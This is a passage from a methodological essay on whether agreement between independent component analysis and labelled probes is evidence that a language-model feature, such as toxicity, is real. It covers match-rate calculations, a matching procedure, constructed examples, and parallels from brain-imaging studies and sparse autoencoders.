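A match is strong evidence that a feature is real, because real features are 15 times as likely to match as false ones. A failure to match is only weak evidence against a feature, since most real features also fail to match. The table shows how this changes with the match rates, still starting from even odds.

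| Illustrative case | Match rate, real features | Match rate, false features | Probability real after a match | Probability real after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Rare, well-separated class on one direction | 90% | 2% | 98% | 9% |
| Balanced and weak, or composite, class | 3% | 2% | 60% | 50% |
| Component chosen and tested on the same labels | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

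The prior probability matters too. If the researcher had given the feature only a 10% chance of being real, a match at the baseline rates would raise that to 62.5%.

This calculation leaves out confounds, which are real features but not the intended ones. Suppose the researcher gives a 40% chance that the probe has found toxicity, 40% that it has found text length and 20% that it has fitted noise. If ICA matches toxicity and length 30% of the time each, a match changes the probabilities to 49% for toxicity, 49% for length and 2% for noise. The match nearly rules out noise but doesn't help distinguish toxicity from length.

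If length is easier for ICA to find, with a match rate of 60%, a match lowers the probability that the direction represents toxicity from 40% to 33%. Agreement with ICA can therefore be evidence against the intended interpretation, even though it shows the direction is not noise.

### When to expect a match

A match is most likely when the class is rare, well separated and carried by one selective direction, and when unlabelled data are plentiful. But the class can be too rare. For classes ten standard deviations apart, excess kurtosis falls from 23.5 when the smaller class makes up 1% of the activations to 8.2 at 0.1% and 1.0 at 0.01%. In a sample of a million, 0.01% is 100 activations, which might all come from one document. The component won't reproduce unless the class appears in many documents.

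If ICA finds no component that matches a feature found with labels, this is only weak evidence against the feature when the class is balanced and weakly separated, when its share of the data is near one of ICA's blind proportions, or when the label is composite and ICA spreads its signal over many components. The evidence is also weak if ICA failed to converge on that layer or if the activations lost dimensions before the fit.

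A researcher can estimate the match rate by planting artificial classes. For example, one could choose 5% of the unlabelled documents at random, shift their activations by four within-class standard deviations along a random direction, and refit ICA. One fit can include twenty such classes, each with its own documents and direction. If ICA recovers 18 of them, its failure to match a real class with similar share and separation is informative, but if it recovers only one, that failure is almost uninformative. Planted classes lie on a single direction, so this control doesn't test how ICA handles composite labels. Their signals are also cleaner than a network's own features, which probably makes the estimated match rate somewhat too high.

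### A procedure for matching

The following procedure keeps the labels out of the ICA fit and keeps the choice of components separate from the test:

1. Choose the layer and the number of components, fit ICA to unlabelled documents, and check that the components reproduce. Then freeze the centring, whitening and rotation.
2. Divide the labelled documents into a selection set and a test set. No document should appear in either set and also in the unlabelled data.
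3. On the selection set, train the probe and measure the gap between the class means on every component. Choose the component with the largest gap, and the five with the largest gaps.
4. On the test set, measure what share of the class signal the chosen components carry.
5. Repeat the selection and the test with random rotations in place of the ICA rotation, and again with labels shuffled between documents.
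6. Compare the AUROC of the chosen component with that of the probe on the test set.
7. Repeat the test on texts in which the suspected confounds do not differ between the classes.
8. Change the component's score inside the network and see whether the output changes in the expected way.

Liu and Han meet the main requirement of step 1, because they did not tailor their text to any benchmark.

Step 4 uses the fixed total of class signal in whitened coordinates. Let $\hat\delta_i$ be the measured class-mean gap on component $i$, with $n$ test examples in each class. Sampling noise adds about $2/n$ to each squared gap, so an estimate of the share carried by component $i$ is

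$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\hat\delta_i^2 - 2/n}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \hat\delta_j^2 - 2d/n}.$$

The sum must cover all $d$ whitened dimensions, even if ICA returned fewer components. Otherwise the share could be high even if the fit discarded most of the class signal, because it would be measured only against what was left. The subtraction matters when labels are scarce, because noise adds to the sum. With 768 dimensions and 200 test examples per class, it adds 7.7, which is more than the whole class signal in most of the examples so far.

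The vector of gaps points along the linear discriminant in whitened coordinates. A component's share is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between the component and the discriminant, which equals the squared correlation between their scores on the unlabelled data.

Step 5 needs both controls. Shuffling the labels shows what selection alone can produce when no class signal exists. The random rotations test whether ICA concentrated the signal. Shuffling can't test this because, if the classes are far apart, a component from an arbitrary rotation can also pass. In 768 dimensions, the best component of a random rotation carries a median of about 1.4% of the class signal, and more than 2.1% in only one case in twenty. The best five together carry about 6%.

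An AUROC close to 1 can also hide important differences. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore worth reporting for both the component and the probe.

Confounds that a researcher can measure are easier to handle. If the confound is text length, one can compare toxic and harmless texts of equal length. Another option is to add measurements of the confound to the data before fitting ICA. *Inferring task-related networks using independent component analysis in magnetoencephalography*, which looked for brain networks involved in a memory task, did this with signals from both eyeballs, making a single component for eye-related activity more likely. For language models,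 one could similarly add text length or token position to the activations. Unlike the methods that add the class label to the data, this doesn't use the labels.

In step 8, the researcher adds a multiple of the component's writing direction to the activation. The researcher also makes shifts of the same size along random directions and along other components, to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the output. If raising the component makes the network's text more toxic without changing its length or topic, the component has passed a test that neither a probe nor ICA can provide. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may also carry the information elsewhere.

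*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used ICA to group neurons into networks. Masking certain key networks, typically less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the model's performance. This general loss of performance shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't link a component to any particular class.

### One match and one failure

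Two constructed examples show what the measurements could look like, each with 1,000 test examples per class and a full-dimensional fit to 768 dimensions.

In the first case, 5% of the unlabelled texts belong to the class, $D$ is 4, and the unlabelled corpus is large enough for ICA to find most of the class direction. In the second case, half of the unlabelled texts belong to the class, $D$ is 3, and a hundred components share the signal equally.

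| Measurement on the test set | Rare class on one direction | Balanced composite class |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared gaps | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| Sum after subtracting noise of 1.5 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Squared gap on the chosen component | 8.1 | 0.03 |
| Share carried by the chosen component | 89% | 1% |
| AUROC of the chosen component | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| AUROC of the linear discriminant | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Detected at 1% false alarms, component | 90% | 2% |
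| Detected at 1% false alarms, discriminant | 95% | 75% |

For the rare class, one component carries 89% of the class signal and lies about 19 degrees from the discriminant in whitened coordinates. A random rotation rarely produces a component that carries more than 2.1%. If the component's AUROC stays near 0.99 on texts of equal length, length is not the explanation, but if it falls to 0.6, ICA and the probe have both mostly found text length.

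No ICA component matches the composite class. The best component carries a smaller share of the signal than it typically would under a random rotation, because ICA has spread the signal perfectly evenly. Yet the corrected sum of 2.8 shows that the activations separate the classes well. The missing match is therefore not evidence against the probe, and discarding the probe's direction would lose a classifier with an AUROC of 0.98.

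A sensible next step is to replace the composite label with narrower ones, such as insults, threats and slurs, and match each one separately. Each may be rare and have its own component. If the probe's direction is close to a weighted sum of these components, they support it indirectly. But every extra label adds another chance of an accidental match, so the random rotations should go through the same series of attempts.

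### ICA as a second method in published studies

The closest example in a language model concerns order instead of a two-way class. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models such as Llama 2 7B a list of seven boxes and their contents ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M"), then asked what one box contained. They ran PCA on the activations at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers, one principal component increased with the box's place in the list. Moving the activation along this component changed the answer. After one step, for instance, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone instead of the coffee.

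They then checked this result with ICA, which gave a similar picture of the activations and had similar effects on the model's answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If they ran standard FastICA with the same number of components, its PCA step restricted both methods to the same subspace, so only the axes within it could differ. All the activations also came from the list task, in which order was one of the main things that varied.

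Dai and colleagues also used partial least squares, which finds directions using labels, in this case each box's place in the list. The first partial least squares direction and the first principal component each predicted the order almost perfectly. This comparison is more informative than the one with ICA because the two methods have different objectives and only partial least squares uses the labels.

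Their most convincing check tested whether the direction might represent token position rather than order, since a box later in the list is also further along in the text. They put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which changes every position but not the order. The component's scores were still strongly correlated with order and had almost no correlation with position. Agreement between PCA, ICA and partial least squares could not have ruled out token position, since all three would have found a position direction too.

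Myntti and colleagues applied ICA to embeddings of English and French translation pairs. The embeddings from multilingual-e5-large-instruct had a clear peak, with the language difference concentrated in a few components, while those from embedding-gemma-300m had none. The second model also scored lower on the English–French benchmark, and its representation of language may well be less linear. But the peak could also be missing because the 32-component fit spread the language direction across many components or did not recover it. Training a language probe on the same embeddings would distinguish these cases.

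Brain imaging has a longer history of such comparisons. The usual labelled method there is the general linear model. It tests whether the signal in each voxel (a small volume of the brain) follows the known timing of a task, while ICA doesn't use the timing.

In the largest comparison here, *Independent component analysis: a reliable alternative to general linear model for task-based fMRI*, Gkiatis, Garganis and colleagues (2023) mapped language areas in 20 healthy volunteers and 60 patients under evaluation for brain surgery. Experts judged the maps from 259 scans. ICA and the general linear model did equally well in the volunteers, but ICA did better in both groups of patients, whose movement or difficulty with the task can make the general linear model's assumed timing wrong. With both methods available, 240 scans (93%) gave reliable results.

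The surgeons asked whether at least one method gave a usable map, so adding ICA increased the number of successes. A researcher who instead accepts only features found by both methods gets fewer results but can trust each one more. Both methods analysed the same scans in the surgeons' comparison, so their agreement isn't evidence that a new scan would give the same map.

Smaller studies show that either method can miss what the other detects. *Functional MRI during Hippocampal Deep Brain Stimulation in the Healthy Rat Brain* reports that ICA found the same one-sided response as the label-based general linear model, and also a response on both sides of the brain in areas far from the stimulation. The paper suggests that the general linear model misses delayed responses because it assumes a particular response shape.

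*Spatiotemporal Segregation of Neural Response to Auditory Stimulation* compared ICA with a general linear model, which used labels. ICA found some regions that the linear model didn't, but the linear model showed clearer responses in the cochlear nuclei and the medial geniculate bodies, two relay stations on the pathway from the ear to the cortex. Rejecting every response that ICA didn't show clearly would have meant rejecting responses to sound in places where anatomy predicts them.

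The methods can also agree on where an effect occurs but not on how it is organised. In *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA*, the general linear model and ICA found task-related changes in the same regions. The general linear model put increases and decreases in separate regions, while ICA found extensive overlap between components that increased and components that decreased.

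A component can match one label and still respond to others. *Stimulus-Related Independent Component and Voxel-Wise Analysis of Human Brain Activity* compared annotations of a film's soundtrack with components of brain activity from people watching the film. One component in the auditory cortex followed a model of the soundtrack with an $R^2$ of 0.64. It was most sensitive to speech, but also responded to music and lead singing. A researcher who had annotated only speech could easily have called it a speech component. It is just as important to test a toxicity component against related labels such as anger, profanity and informal style.

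The most persuasive series of studies began with a decomposition and then replicated the finding on new data. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, recorded brain responses to 165 natural sounds and decomposed them with a method closely related to ICA. One component responded selectively to music. This selectivity was diluted in the raw voxels, where several components overlap, so a voxel-by-voxel search could easily miss it.

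*Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training* (Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues, 2021) found a very similar component in ten people with almost no musical training, using 192 sounds. *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues, 2022) found distinct music- and speech-selective responses in recordings from inside the skull, along with a population that responds to singing but not to instrumental music or speech. These recordings don't share fMRI's measurement errors. Such replications rule out far more alternative explanations than running a second algorithm on the original scans would.

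A related experiment shows how to reuse a frozen decomposition. In the 2015 data, six components explained over 80% of the response variance after correction for noise. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* learned voxel weights that reproduced those six response patterns in participants from the earlier study, then applied the same weights to their responses in a new experiment. The new sounds could not affect which components were found, just as labelled texts cannot affect a frozen ICA fit.

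### A second labelled dataset, or a sparse autoencoder?

For most probes, a second labelled dataset from a different source is a better check than ICA. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of real features and 5% of false ones carry over to the new dataset. If a feature that starts with a 50% chance of being real carries over, that chance rises to 95%, about as much as with an ICA match. If it doesn't carry over, the chance falls to 10%, whereas a failed ICA match leaves it at 42%. A second dataset also removes confounds specific to the original one.

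Testing a direction on a second dataset can't remove a confound that both datasets share, such as toxic texts being shorter in both. It also doesn't show that the direction corresponds to one feature in the network. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent, and that such directions worked across 12 models and three held-out benchmarks. But it cautions that probing does not isolate a unique computational feature. ICA is useful because a single matching component would show that the direction also stands out without labels.

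SAE features have the same advantage as ICA components, and a large SAE has more room for rare concepts. But the larger dictionary also makes chance matches more likely. With 200 examples per class, the best of 131,072 unrelated features would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.63 on the data used to choose it, compared with 0.60 for the best of 768. These estimates assume continuous scores, but most SAE features are zero on most inputs, so shuffling the labels gives a more reliable baseline.

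SAEs don't protect against confounds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tested classifiers for malicious prompts, used an SAE of that size on Llama 3.1 8B and found that its features were also susceptible to dataset shortcuts. If an SAE feature, an ICA component and a probe all track the source of the texts, their agreement isn't evidence that they detect malice. Multiplying the evidence from the ICA match by the evidence from the SAE match would therefore be a mistake, because it treats the two as independent.

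Disagreement between ICA and an SAE can still be informative, because ICA components and SAE features respond differently across a passage. In a sentence about depositing a check at the bank, Liu and Han found that the strongest SAE features in GPT-2 Small mostly peaked at one token or a short span, while several ICA components varied smoothly across neighbouring words. If a toxicity probe matches an SAE feature that is active only on particular swear words, but doesn't match any ICA component that stays active through an insulting passage, the probe may be detecting those words rather than toxicity. Running the probe on insults without swear words would test this.
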